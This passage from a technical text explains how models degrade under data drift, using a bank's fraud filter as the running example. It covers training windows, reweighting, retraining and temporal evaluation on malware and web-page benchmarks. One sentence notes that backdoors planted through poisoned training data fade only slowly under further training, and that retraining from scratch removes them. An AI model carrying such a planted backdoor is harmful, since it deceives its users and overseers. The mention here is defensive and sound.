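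Developers now offer tabular foundation models. TabPFN, the best-known series, is trained on a very large number of artificial tables. It takes the bank's labelled payments and the new payments together as input and predicts the new payments' labels in one pass, without further training. Developers call this in-context learning.

*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine such models on three datasets whose test cases differ from the training cases, for instance by region. All nine did worse after the shift, by 0.003 to 0.060 depending on the type of shift. Models that did better before the shift also tended to do better after it, as with older methods.

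In a larger comparison, *Beyond IID* (2026) tested three tabular foundation models against eight conventional models on 142 datasets. The foundation models did best on small tables with random splits, but they trailed tuned conventional models when the test data came later than the training data. *Beyond IID* attributes most of this gap to dataset size. Of the datasets with date-based splits, 57% had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others, and foundation models do poorly on large tables. After controlling for size, the paper found no significant effect from date-based splits.

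That is weak evidence that drift does no particular harm to these models. Judging from the percentages, only about ten datasets had both a date-based split and fewer than 100,000 rows, too few to rule out a moderate effect. Developers of TabPFN and of a competing foundation model helped write the paper, as did a developer of RealMLP, one of the conventional networks in the comparison.

*TabPFN-3.5* (2026), Prior Labs' report on the version it released that September, gives results on the same benchmark. Tuned ensembles of MLPs still scored highest on the datasets with date-based splits. The new model matched its best competitors on datasets with fewer than 100,000 rows. The bank handles 100,000 payments a day, so it could stay below that size only by training the model on a small sample of its history.

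*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (Helli, Schnurr and colleagues, 2024) describes a model built mainly to handle drift, unlike these general-purpose models. An ordinary TabPFN learns from artificial tables generated by random networks of cause and effect, in which the strength of each link is fixed. Helli and colleagues made some of these strengths change over time, and used a second random network to determine how. The model also receives the period of each case, so it can learn to recognise a trend in the labelled periods and extend it to later ones.

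On 18 small datasets, the model raised accuracy on later periods to 0.744, from 0.688 for the strongest competitor, and AUC from 0.786 to 0.832. Fitting and predicting took 10.9 seconds on average. This gain is much larger than most robustness methods have achieved. In Wild-Time, an earlier benchmark that Helli and colleagues summarise, none of 13 methods consistently beat ordinary training. But eight of the 18 datasets used to test the model were artificial, and *Beyond IID* did not include it. The model should work best when change follows a pattern that is already visible, such as steady growth in phone payments, and less well on something like a new scam, which has no earlier trend to extend.

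Tree ensembles and simpler networks remain hard to beat on large tables. Cai and Ye's adjustment for dates improved the plain MLP more than it improved stronger networks, and ensembles that made no adjustment for time still performed well.

### The time until the next retraining

How much weight to give to decay depends on how old the model will be while it is in use. With a label delay of $L$ and retraining at intervals of $T$, the newest labelled payments are on average $L+T/2$ old. Suppose the filter's recall starts at $a$ on fresh payments and falls by $b$ a month. Its average recall in use is then

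$$a - b\left(L + \frac{T}{2}\right).$$

Suppose two fraud filters have the same false positive rate. With fully up-to-date training data, filter A would catch 80% of frauds and filter B 74%, but A loses 2 percentage points for each month its data ages, while B loses 1. They catch the same share at six months. Labels take two months to arrive, so with monthly retraining the newest training data is two and a half months old on average, and A catches 75% against 71.5% for B. With yearly retraining the average age is eight months, and B catches 66% against 64% for A.

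The two filters tie when the bank retrains every eight months, because A's lead over B in the first four months offsets its deficit in the last four. The bank should therefore compare the filters' average performance over the whole period of use, not just at the end, and weight the average by the number of payments if payment volume changes. It should base that period on how often it actually retrains. A plan to retrain monthly is no reason to choose A if approvals usually delay each new version for most of a year.

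How easily a model can be updated can matter as much as how slowly its accuracy decays. A tabular foundation model can take in new labelled payments as part of its input, without a new training run, which makes a short $T$ easier to achieve. This does not reduce $L$, and *Beyond IID* found that each prediction still requires a lot of computation.

The bank can estimate $a$ and $b$ by making a matrix like Holzinger and Colletti's from its own records. With two years of labelled payments, it could train each candidate on data up to the end of each month and test it on every later month. Comparing models with different cutoffs on the same test month would separate the accuracy lost to older training data from the difficulty of that month.

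Such a test will probably underestimate decay for a filter that relies on new cues, because the fraudsters in the old records had no reason to fake features that the bank's filter ignored at the time.

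## Training: how much of the past to learn from

Once the bank has chosen a model, it must decide how far back its training data should go. For a forecast of a single number, the trade-off between having too few examples and including outdated ones has an exact solution.

### The best window for a steady drift

Suppose the bank wants to forecast tomorrow's value of a mean that rises by $d$ every day. Each day it observes the mean plus random noise with variance $s^2$, and it forecasts by averaging its last $w$ observations.

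Those days lie between 1 and $w$ days before tomorrow. Their average age is $(w+1)/2$ days, so the forecast is too low by $d(w+1)/2$ on average. Averaging $w$ days of independent noise leaves a variance of $s^2/w$. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance:

$$E(w) = \frac{d^2(w+1)^2}{4} + \frac{s^2}{w}.$$

The table uses $d = 0.05$ and $s^2 = 1$.

| Window | Error from staleness | Error from noise | Total |
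|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.003 | 1.000 | 1.00 |
| 9 days | 0.063 | 0.111 | 0.17 |
| 30 days | 0.601 | 0.033 | 0.63 |
| 100 days | 6.376 | 0.010 | 6.39 |

The best window is nine days. In general, the best $w$ satisfies $w^2(w+1) = 2s^2/d^2$, so it is roughly the cube root of $2s^2/d^2$ and changes slowly with the drift. Doubling the drift shortens it only from nine days to six. The bank doesn't have to find the best window exactly, because every window from 6 to 13 days has an error below 0.20.

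A label delay raises the error much more than a slightly wrong window length does. If labels take 60 days to arrive, every day in the window is 60 days older, and the lowest possible error rises from 0.17 to 9.9. The best window also shrinks from nine days to three, because the error grows with the square of the data's age, so an extra day adds more error when the data are already old.

If the drift is steady, the bank could avoid the bias by fitting a straight line to the last $w$ days and extending it to tomorrow. The only error left is noise, with variance $s^2(4w+2)/(w(w-1))$. A line needs about 25 days to match the nine-day average, and with 100 days its expected squared error is only 0.04. But if the mean stops rising, then twenty days later the line through the last 100 days overshoots by 0.67. Its expected squared error is then 0.49, compared with 0.11 for the nine-day average.

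### Jumps, seasons and unknown drift

After a sudden change, the best window usually starts at the change. If the mean jumped by 2 three days ago and was otherwise constant, averaging the last three days gives an error of 0.33, and averaging nine days gives 1.89. But if the jump was only 0.5, the nine-day average is better, with an error of 0.22 compared with 0.33 for the three-day average.

When a change recurs, the model should learn from separate periods of the past rather than one continuous stretch. To prepare for Christmas shopping, the bank might combine the last few weeks with the same season in earlier years. With three years of records it has only three Decembers, so it will find it hard to tell a recurring pattern from one that happened to appear twice.

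In practice, the bank does not know $d$ or the date of the last jump. One solution is to start with a short window and lengthen it until the estimate changes too much. *An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) describes an algorithm that compares the estimates from the longer and shorter windows. If they differ by less than a threshold, any drift was negligible and the algorithm continues. Otherwise it stops and keeps the shorter window.

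Suppose the mean jumped by 2 ten days ago, and the bank doubles its window at each step. Going from 8 days to 16 adds six days from before the jump, which moves the average by 0.75. Noise alone would typically move it by 0.25, so the bank has good reason to stop at 8 days. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (2023), Mazzetto and Upfal prove that a method of this kind comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee possible for someone who knew the drift. For a classifier, the method needs labelled examples, so it cannot detect a change before the labels arrive.

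### Weights instead of a window

A window counts each example fully or not at all. The bank can instead give each period $k$ steps back its own weight $\beta_k$ and minimise the weighted loss

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k\,\hat{R}_{T+1-k}(f),$$

where $\hat{R}_t$ is the average loss on examples from period $t$. A common choice is to make the weights fall by half every so many weeks.

*Optimal Empirical Risk Minimization under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Jeong, Johari and colleagues, 2025) derives the best weights for data that drift through many small random changes. The error again splits into a part from the change between periods and a part from limited samples. When most of the error comes from limited samples, weighting all the data equally is best. When most of it comes from change, the best weights favour the newest period or fall exponentially with age, depending on how the random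 changes are correlated over time. The paper's method, RIDER, either mixes these three patterns in proportions chosen by testing on past data or estimates the weights directly.

RIDER was tested on forecasts of next-day volatility for 15 stock indices, with a model refitted every week. It had lower errors than pooling all the data or using only the last ten weeks, but it did no better than ordinary exponential weights, which are much simpler.

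Jeong and colleagues took 11 kinds of network trained on the yearbook portraits from before 1970 and refitted the last layer of each with RIDER's weights. Accuracy on later portraits rose for ten of them, and for the network with ordinary training it rose from 80.9% to 84.0%. They compared the refitted networks with the original ones, so some of the gain may come from refitting the layer rather than from RIDER's weights. A similar step did not help on Rubachev and colleagues' industrial tables.

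### Reweighting old examples to match new inputs

Age is only a rough guide to whether an example is still relevant. If customers have moved to phone payments, an old phone payment may be more useful than a recent card payment. Importance weighting uses this idea to correct for covariate shift. With $P$ for the old distribution and $Q$ for the new one, each old example gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)},$$

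and training minimises the weighted average loss. If $Q(y \mid x) = P(y \mid x)$, then

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[w(x)\,\ell(f(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_Q\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

so the weighted loss on old payments is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new ones, without a single new label.

To estimate the weights, Dive into Deep Learning recommends training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a payment a probability $p$ of being new, the payment's weight is $p/(1-p)$.

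The correction fails if the relation between inputs and labels has changed. The full ratio is

$$\frac{Q(x,y)}{P(x,y)} = \frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \times \frac{Q(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x)},$$

and the bank cannot estimate the second factor without new labels. Suppose small charges from unfamiliar merchants used to be fraudulent and are now innocent. If they have also become more common, importance weighting gives the old, misleading examples extra weight. Jeong and colleagues cite research that found covariate shift alone often doesn't describe real datasets.

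Extreme weights also waste data. A weighted average of $n$ examples has about as much noise as an unweighted average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

examples, a number called the effective sample size. Suppose half of all payments now come from phones, and the bank has 10,000 old ones. If 10% of these were phone payments, each gets a weight of 5, the others get 0.56, and the effective size is 3,600. If only 1% were, each gets a weight of 50, and the effective size falls to about 400. If none were, the weight would have to be infinite, and no reweighting can supply the missing cases.

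Developers often cap the weights. In the second case, a cap of 10 raises the effective size to about 2,900, but phone payments then make up only 17% of the weighted data instead of half. If the model already fits phone payments well, weighting adds noise and brings little benefit.

Label shift has its own version, in which each example gets the weight $Q(y)/P(y)$. The bank can estimate the new base rate $\pi$ from the share of payments that its filter flags. The filter flags 80% of frauds and 1% of genuine payments, so

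$$\text{share flagged} = 0.80\,\pi + 0.01\,(1-\pi).$$

On the day fraud halved, the filter flagged 1,395 of 100,000 payments, and the equation correctly gives 0.5%. On the day fraudsters evaded the filter, it flagged 1,390, and the equation gives 0.49%, although the true rate was still 1%. Using that estimate, the bank would halve the weight of frauds in its training data just as more of them were getting through.

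### Relations that last

Another approach, the invariance method, compares past periods to find patterns that stay the same. Suppose an unfamiliar merchant correctly indicated fraud 80% of the time in each of three years, while a mismatched address did so 95%, 90% and then 85% of the time. Ordinary training gives more weight to the address because its average is higher. An invariance method would give more weight to the merchant because its relation to fraud did not change.

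Researchers have several ways of encouraging this. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) penalises the model if the best classifier for its internal features differs between periods. CORAL makes those features have similar statistics in every period. GroupDRO minimises the loss in the worst period rather than the average loss:

$$\min_f\,\max_t\,\hat{R}_t(f).$$

All of these methods need the past to be informative about future change. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (2024) explicitly assumes that a relation shared by the training environments will hold in every environment the model may encounter. An opponent can break that relation at any time. For example, fraudsters could start buying from familiar merchants next year, even after three years of stable behaviour. CORAL has another weakness, because if fraud really did become rarer, features that predict fraud well should not have the same statistics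 in every period.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested these methods on six tasks with dated data, training each model on earlier years and testing it on later ones. Besides the portrait task, the models had to identify land use in satellite images, predict hospital readmissions and deaths from patients' records, and sort HuffPost headlines and arXiv papers into categories. Because the data had no natural groups, *Wild-Time* used overlapping windows of time as the groups that IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO compare.

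The table gives average scores on the later years, in per cent. The score is AUC for predicting deaths and accuracy for the other tasks. Fine-tuning trains the model on one period at a time, in date order.

| Task | Ordinary, same period | Ordinary, later | IRM | CORAL | GroupDRO | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 77.1 | 82.0 |
| Satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 45.0 | 49.4 | 43.9 | 44.3 |
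| Readmissions | 73.0 | 61.3 | 56.5 | 57.3 | 56.1 | 62.2 |
| Deaths | 90.9 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 63.4 |
| Headlines | 79.4 | 70.4 | 70.2 | 70.1 | 69.5 | 69.6 |
| Papers | 53.8 | 45.9 | 35.8 | 42.3 | 39.1 | 50.3 |

The three invariance methods beat ordinary training in only 4 of 18 comparisons, three of them on hospital deaths. Even those wins may be luck, because ordinary training's score on deaths had a standard deviation of 9 points across random seeds, and the largest gain was 5 points. The losses on satellite images and papers were much larger than the variation in ordinary training's scores there.

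Gradual change may partly explain these poor results. Overlapping windows contain mostly the same examples, so the methods have little variation to learn what is stable from.

Later comparisons have mostly agreed. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods did about as well as ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark that mainly tests shifts between sources and groups rather than over time. The paper's own new method beat ordinary training on almost all the datasets. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, repeated the test on four of the Wild-Time datasets, retraining at each date and testing on the next 3 to 10 years. No method, including IRM, CORAL and GroupDRO, was consistently best.

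### Extrapolating the model itself

Madaan and colleagues also tested whether a developer can predict the next model from earlier ones. If $\theta_t$ stands for the parameters after training on period $t$, the simplest forecast continues the last change:

$$\tilde{\theta} = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}).$$

This resembles extending the line in the example of the drifting mean. It worked on artificial data with a linear model, whose parameters moved smoothly along with the true ones, but it worked badly for neural networks. Many different sets of parameters give a network the same behaviour, so some of the change in parameters from one trained network to the next has nothing to do with the data.

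Extrapolation consistently did worse than using the latest model. To see whether a better choice of $\alpha$ would help, Madaan and colleagues chose it for a news-summarising task using data from the future, which wouldn't be available in practice. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, which means moving back towards the previous model. Averaging old and new models generally hurt too. Shrinking all the latest model's parameters by a constant factor helped on two news tasks but not on the Wild-Time datasets.

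*Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) reports much better results for LoTiC, a new way of modelling change over time. LoTiC adapts large networks that other developers have trained on broad data. On the portraits, it made 20.5 to 37.8% fewer errors than the strongest competing method, and it came first in nine of ten settings with real data.

LoTiC's result is a serious counterexample to the claim that nothing beats ordinary training, but it comes from the developers' own comparison. Many of the methods that disappointed in Wild-Time had also succeeded on earlier benchmarks. LoTiC would be more convincing if an independent group got similar gains on new datasets while using only past data to choose the settings. For now, a bank should treat such methods as candidates to test against a plain model trained on recent data.

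### Starting from the old weights

The bank can train each new version from random parameters or continue from the old version. Continuing usually needs less computation. Dive into Deep Learning recommends it when change is slow, with a few update steps on new data. After a drastic change in what the labels mean, it suggests collecting new labels and training from scratch.

Continuing to train an existing network can make it less accurate than training a new one, even when the world has not changed. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (Ash and Adams, 2019) studied this effect. According to *When Does Re-initialization Work?* (2022), data arrived in chunks, and after each chunk the researchers trained two networks on everything received so far. One started from random parameters each time, and the other started from its previous parameters. The second did significantly worse on held-out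 data, although both had the same examples. One of the datasets was CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs without dates, so drift does not explain the gap.

Ash and Adams trace the problem to an imbalance in the gradients, the corrections that examples call for during training. A network that already fits the old examples gets small gradients from them and large ones from the new examples. Their remedy, shrink and perturb, starts each round from

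$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \lambda\,\theta_{\text{old}} + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{random}},$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and a small $\gamma$. Shrinking the parameters makes the network less confident but largely preserves what it has learned, and the old and new examples then produce gradients of more similar size. Ash and Adams report that this closed the gap.

A network that keeps training through many rounds may also become worse at learning anything new, a problem called loss of plasticity. One possible cause is that parameters grow during training. If they double in size, a correction of the same size changes their direction by only half as much. Madaan and colleagues measured such growth in networks trained on month after month of news, but not in networks restarted each month. They cite a 2024 *Nature* paper by Dohare and colleagues, *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*,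 among the earlier evidence. Growth alone does not show that a network has lost the ability to learn. In Madaan and colleagues' experiments, networks that kept training predicted future news better than those restarted each month from a pretrained model, probably because the restarted networks saw only one month of news.

Continued training also preserves the effects of bad data. If the bank discovers that someone planted examples two months ago, it can delete them from the dataset, but the model's current parameters still reflect them. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor only slowly. Retraining from scratch on the cleaned data removes the influence of the deleted examples.

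### Forgetting

When a network trains only on new examples, the loss doesn't measure its errors on old ones, so its performance on them can fall sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It is expensive for a bank only if the old pattern returns, as a seasonal one does every December.

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old examples into each new round. Another method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), estimates which parameters matter most for the old data and penalises changes to them:

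$$\text{loss on new data} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j - \theta_j^{\text{old}})^2,$$

where $F_j$ measures the importance of parameter $j$. EWC does not need the old examples during later training, but it can slow down learning.

Protection helps on later data in some tasks but not others. In Wild-Time, EWC predicted later readmissions with 66.4% accuracy, compared with 62.2% for fine-tuning without protection and 61.3% for ordinary training. EWC did worse than fine-tuning on the portraits, and on the satellite images ordinary training on all the past data beat both by about 10 points.

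### Eleven years of web pages

The choice matters a great deal for language models because retraining them from scratch is so expensive. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) tested it with 114 snapshots of the web, dating from May 2013 to July 2024, from the public archive Common Crawl. They trained models with up to 3 billion parameters on the first snapshot, then updated them on the other 113 in order. In the main runs, the first snapshot took 110 billion of the 440 billion tokens (word fragments), which left about 2.9 billion for each update.

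The alternative was to retrain from scratch about every two years on all the snapshots available by then. This produced seven models and used 1.16 trillion tokens in total, 2.6 times as many.

Li and colleagues tested every version on held-out pages from every month. They measured the average loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and subtracted the score of a model trained from scratch on all the months. Lower is better, and a difference of 0.08 means about 8% higher perplexity.

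| Updating method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pages only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New pages only, EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Half new pages, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| The same, with smaller and smaller steps | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Equal shares for all months so far | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Retraining every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

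Replay, which mixes old pages into each update, nearly eliminated forgetting. When old pages made up half of each update and the training steps got smaller over the years, the model matched periodic retraining when tested on earlier months and did better on current and later ones. Giving every month an equal share worked less well because the newest month's share kept shrinking, falling to less than 1%, or about 26 million tokens, by the last update.

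Li and colleagues found a real saving, but only by comparing the updated model with all seven retrained models combined. The updated model trained on 440 billion tokens, twice as many as the largest retrained model. With only 220 billion tokens, the same method did worse than periodic retraining when tested on earlier, current and later months. Retraining also did poorly on current months partly because the latest retrained model could be almost two years old. The result supports updating for someone who needs a fresh version every month, but the support is weaker for someone who needs only the best possible model at the end.

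All the methods did much worse on pages from later months, and training on new pages alone did slightly better there than any form of replay. A developer who cares only about next month's pages has little reason to replay old ones, unless old patterns return.

The best amount of old data depended on the subject, as the half-lives of Reddit forums did. Li and colleagues tested the models on documentation for two programming libraries, NumPy, which they date to 1995, and PyTorch, released in 2016. For the current version of each, replaying half lowered the NumPy score from 0.070 to 0.038 but raised the PyTorch score from −0.002 to 0.032. Replay helped with mathematics questions and hurt with programming questions from Stack Overflow. The models also retained some older facts without replay. Performance on a given month's Wikipedia facts sometimes peaked years after the model had trained on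 that month's pages, presumably because later pages repeated those facts.

The bank's choice is easier if it uses a tree ensemble, which takes little computation to retrain from scratch each month. It then avoids the problems of old parameters and only has to choose the data. Genuine payments are so plentiful that it can train on every fraud and only a small random sample of the genuine payments. But it should draw both from the same dates. If it combined a year of frauds with a week of genuine payments, the model could learn to recognise old payments instead of fraudulent ones, much as the blood test could have learned to recognise students.

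## Evaluation: why a random test set misleads

In the fifth step of Guo's tutorial, developers test the model on data they set aside after shuffling. If the bank shuffles a year of payments and sets aside 20%, almost every test payment will have been made within a second or two of a payment in the training set. The training set will also contain frauds similar to most of those in the test set. Suppose a gang made ten similar fraudulent payments that year and one of them is in the test set. The chance that the other nine are all there too is $0.2^9$, or about one in two million, so the filter has almost certainly trained on a payment by the same gang. In use, the filter will have to detect fraud by new gangs without having trained on any of their payments, and its newest training data will be at least 60 days old.

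A random split therefore measures interpolation, or how well the model fills gaps within a period it has already seen, whereas deployment requires extrapolation to a later period. A random test is still worth running, because a filter that fails it has learned little beyond its training examples. But a filter that passes may be relying on patterns that will soon stop holding. A temporal split can reveal this and, as TabReD showed, can also change which model performs best.

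### Five years of Android apps

In *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) measured the difference on 259,230 Android apps dated from January 2014 to December 2018. They tested two malware detectors, Drebin (a linear SVM) and DeepDrebin (a neural network), which use the same features, such as the permissions an app requests. Kan and colleagues set three conditions for a realistic test.

1. Every training app is older than every test app.
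2. The harmless and malicious apps in each test period come from the same dates. If the malware is older, a detector can learn to recognise old apps instead of malicious ones.
3. The share of malware in the test set is close to its share in the wild. For Android, they found estimates from 6% to 16.3% and settled on 10%.

They then compared tests that met these conditions with tests that broke them. Their random test was ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into ten random parts and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other nine. The table gives F1 in per cent, first for Drebin and then for DeepDrebin.

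| Split | 10% malware in training and test | 90% in training, 10% in test | 10% in training, 90% in test | 90% in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85 / 84 | 55 / 51 | 91 / 88 | 98 / 98 |
| Test apps both older and newer than training apps | 64 / 62 | 48 / 38 | 71 / 66 | 49 / 92 |
| Harmless and malicious apps from different dates | 30 / 37 | 42 / 42 | 31 / 39 | 77 / 78 |
| All test apps newer, dates matched | 47 / 36 | 39 / 39 | 53 / 39 | 80 / 84 |

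Moving from the random split to the realistic one cut F1 from 85% to 47% for Drebin and from 84% to 36% for DeepDrebin. Malware made up 10% of the data throughout, so a change in its share cannot explain these falls. DeepDrebin's 36% may be too low, because the paper's counts of false alarms and missed malware imply about 45%. The counts for Drebin agree with its reported 47%.

A high share of malware hides the effect of time. With 90% malware in training and test, the realistic time order still gives F1 scores of 80% and 84%, but flagging every app would score 95% on such a test set. As a result, how much of the inflation is attributed to the malware share and how much to the split depends on which is corrected first. Drebin's F1 falls from 98% in the least realistic setting to 47% in the most realistic. Correcting the share first removes 13 points, and correcting the split then removes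 38. In the opposite order, correcting the split removes 18 points and correcting the share removes 33.

Mismatched dates can raise or lower a score. The first version of *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) used a dataset of 129,728 apps that ended in 2016. Drebin's F1 fell from 91% on a random split to 58% on a realistic one, but mismatched dates raised that 58% to 77%. The later, larger dataset showed a similar drop between the random and realistic splits, but there the mismatch lowered Drebin's score from 47% to 30%. One possible reason is that a shortcut based on an app's age helps only if it still works in the test period.

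Ageing explains only part of the gap between random and temporal scores. Cross-validation trained each detector on nine-tenths of the apps from five years, while the temporal test trained it only on apps from 2014, about a quarter as many. Even with this smaller training set, Drebin averaged an F1 of 75% in the first three months of 2015, so the difference in size probably accounts for no more than about ten points of the gap. By the last three months of 2018, Drebin's average F1 had fallen to 14%.

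To summarise a decline like this, Kan and colleagues use the area under time (AUT),

$$\mathrm{AUT}(\mathbb{P},N) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{\mathbb{P}(X_{k+1})+\mathbb{P}(X_k)}{2},$$

where $\mathbb{P}(X_k)$ is a score such as F1 in test month $k$ and $N$ is the number of months. Monthly scores of 80%, 60% and 40% give an AUT of 60%. The result is close to a plain average, except that the first and last months count half.

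Over all 48 months, Drebin's AUT was 50% and DeepDrebin's was 49%. Drebin's AUT for the four separate years was 72%, 51%, 39% and 39%, but a detector with a steady F1 of 50% would have the same 48-month AUT. A company that replaces its detector every year should look mainly at the first-year figure.

Detector performance declined less over time on other kinds of file. On Windows programs from EMBER, a detector trained on three months of files had an AUT of 80% over the next 21 months. On PDF documents, a detector trained on four weeks of files had an AUT of 97% over the next ten weeks, although ten weeks may be too short for much to change.

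Even the realistic Android test was probably too easy. It left out apps that only one to three antivirus products flagged, which a deployed detector would also have to judge. Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond the TESSERACT* that this cut-off excludes more than 56% of the AndroZoo apps that any product flags.

### The share of fraud in the test set

An unrealistic base rate is easier to correct than an unrealistic split. For a filter with recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$, the precision at a base rate $\pi$ is

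$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The bank's filter has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. Its scores on four test sets would be as follows.

| Fraud in the test set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.8% | 80% | 88.4% |
| 10% | 89.9% | 80% | 84.7% |
| 1% | 44.7% | 80% | 57.3% |
| 0.2% | 13.8% | 80% | 23.6% |

If fraud falls from 1% of payments to 0.2%, the filter catches 160 of the day's 200 frauds and raises 998 false alarms. Its precision falls from 44.7% to 13.8%, even though it is as good as before at telling fraudulent payments from genuine ones. A developer who balanced the two classes for training, and then tested on the same balanced data, would have told the bank to expect a precision of 98.8%.

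The bank can use the formula to convert a test result to whatever base rate it expects, but it needs an accurate false positive rate. At 0.2% fraud, a false positive rate of 1.5% instead of 1% would lower precision from 13.8% to 9.7%. A test set with 1,000 genuine payments would produce about ten false alarms, give or take three, which is too few to rule out the higher rate. The formula also cannot correct for the passage of time, which changes both recall and the false positive rate.

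### Lucky years and unreliable dates

A single temporal split can also mislead. Chow and colleagues trained five detectors on each year from 2014 to 2017 and tested them on the following year, using a dataset with the same number of apps and dates as Kan and colleagues'. Across the four splits, Drebin's AUT was 71%, 75%, 63% and 80%, while MalScan, a graph-based detector, had 45%, 42%, 53% and 83%.

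A researcher who tested only on 2018 would have preferred MalScan, but over the four splits Drebin averaged 72% and MalScan 56%. Chow and colleagues call this temporal luck and recommend reporting the average and standard deviation over several splits. Four splits still give only a rough idea of how much a detector's performance varies.

The dates themselves may be wrong. Each app in this dataset carries the date its code was last modified. Attackers can easily change that date, and Android development tools released after 2016 remove it by default. The date VirusTotal first received an app is a poor substitute, because for malware on Google Play in 2023, it matched the store's upload date no better than a random later date did. Chow and colleagues recommend using the upload date. Banks have less trouble with dates because they record the time of every payment.

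A held-out set also shares any fault in how developers collected the data. In one of Chow and colleagues' experiments, all the harmless training apps came from Google Play and all the malicious ones from other stores. Drebin's F1 was 90% on a random test set with the same arrangement but 8% on one with the stores swapped, because it had learned to recognise the store. Splitting the data by date would not expose this fault if developers collected the later apps in the same way.

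### Testing on each new batch

A single temporal split tests a model that nobody updates, so developers who plan to retrain their model regularly can use rolling evaluation instead. They test the current model on the next batch of cases, record the score, add the batch and its labels to the training data, retrain the model, and repeat with the following batch.

In Kan and colleagues' test, monthly retraining on every app raised Drebin's AUT from 50% to 79% and DeepDrebin's from 49% to 82%, but it required labels for 201,490 apps. Labelling 1% of the apps each month, 1,993 in all, raised the scores to 63% and 65%, almost half of the improvement. A rolling evaluation should therefore use only as many labels as the developers will have.

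It should also reproduce the label delay. The usual procedure makes each label available as soon as the test on its batch is over. In the bank's case, a filter retrained at time $t$ can learn only from the payments

$$\{\,i : t_i + L_i \le t\,\},$$

where $t_i$ is the time of payment $i$ and $L_i$ is its label delay.

Ignoring the label delay makes every filter look better and can hide which one is best. Of the two filters compared earlier, A starts out better but degrades twice as fast as B. With yearly retraining and the real delay, B scores 66% and A scores 64%, but an evaluation that assumed instant labels would score both at 68%.

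Some labels change after they first arrive. Pendlebury and colleagues ended their dataset in 2016 partly because antivirus verdicts take about a year to settle. A detector should be scored against settled verdicts, but one retrained in March 2015 could have learned only from the verdicts available then. Training on settled verdicts gives the detector information from the future, which made detection rates look much higher in Miller and colleagues' study of VirusTotal files. Kan and colleagues describe their results for monthly retraining as an upper bound because of the labelling work, and slow verdicts would lower them further.

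Scoring too early causes a different error. After 30 days, only half the victims of missed frauds have complained. Even if staff had confirmed all 800 frauds that the filter caught in a day, the bank would know of only 100 of the 200 that the filter missed, so it would estimate recall at 89% instead of 80%. The bank should treat scores for the latest 60 days as provisional.

### Stale models and harder data

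As the school portraits showed, a fall in accuracy can come from an out-of-date model or from harder data. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, propose measures that separate the two. They write $A(t,\tau)$ for the accuracy of a model trained on period $t$ and tested on period $\tau$, and compare it with $A(\tau,\tau)$, the accuracy of a model trained on the test period itself. Their temporal adaptation score does this over the next $n$ periods:

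$$\mathrm{TAS}_t = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t,t+k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} A(t+k,t+k)}.$$

On the yearbook portraits, one model trained around 1970 was about 99% accurate in its own period and 77% accurate later, but its score was close to 90%. This implies that up-to-date models averaged about 86% on the later portraits. Of the 22-point drop, about 13 points came from the later portraits being harder and 9 from the model being out of date.

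Iovine and colleagues suggest that an apparently persistent failure to generalise over time may often be slow adaptation. This fairly describes models that developers keep updating. But a model that nobody updates isn't adapting, and it lags because its training data is old.

They also measure a model's stability horizon, the number of periods for which it keeps at least a fraction $\delta$ of the accuracy of an up-to-date model. On satellite images, with $\delta$ set at 60%, a model fine-tuned year by year lasted 5.1 years on average. Up-to-date models were only about 32% accurate, so under this lenient standard a model with 20% accuracy would still have counted as stable.

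Another measure, the drift horizon, is the time until changes in accuracy add up to more than a set threshold. Iovine and colleagues followed each model for at most six years and recorded a 7 if it had not passed the threshold by then. The drift horizon averaged 6.4 years for the fine-tuned model and about six years for most of the others, which they interpret as a common limit. But eight of the fine-tuned model's ten values were 7, so its average mostly reflects the length of the study.

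The adaptation score helps to explain a fall in accuracy but is a poor basis for choosing a model. On the satellite images, a method that limits changes to important parameters scored 80.1% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 75.9%, but fine-tuning was slightly more accurate on later images, at 27.1% against 26.8%. All these measures also need labels from the later periods, so a bank could calculate them only in retrospect.

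### Pretrained models that have read the future

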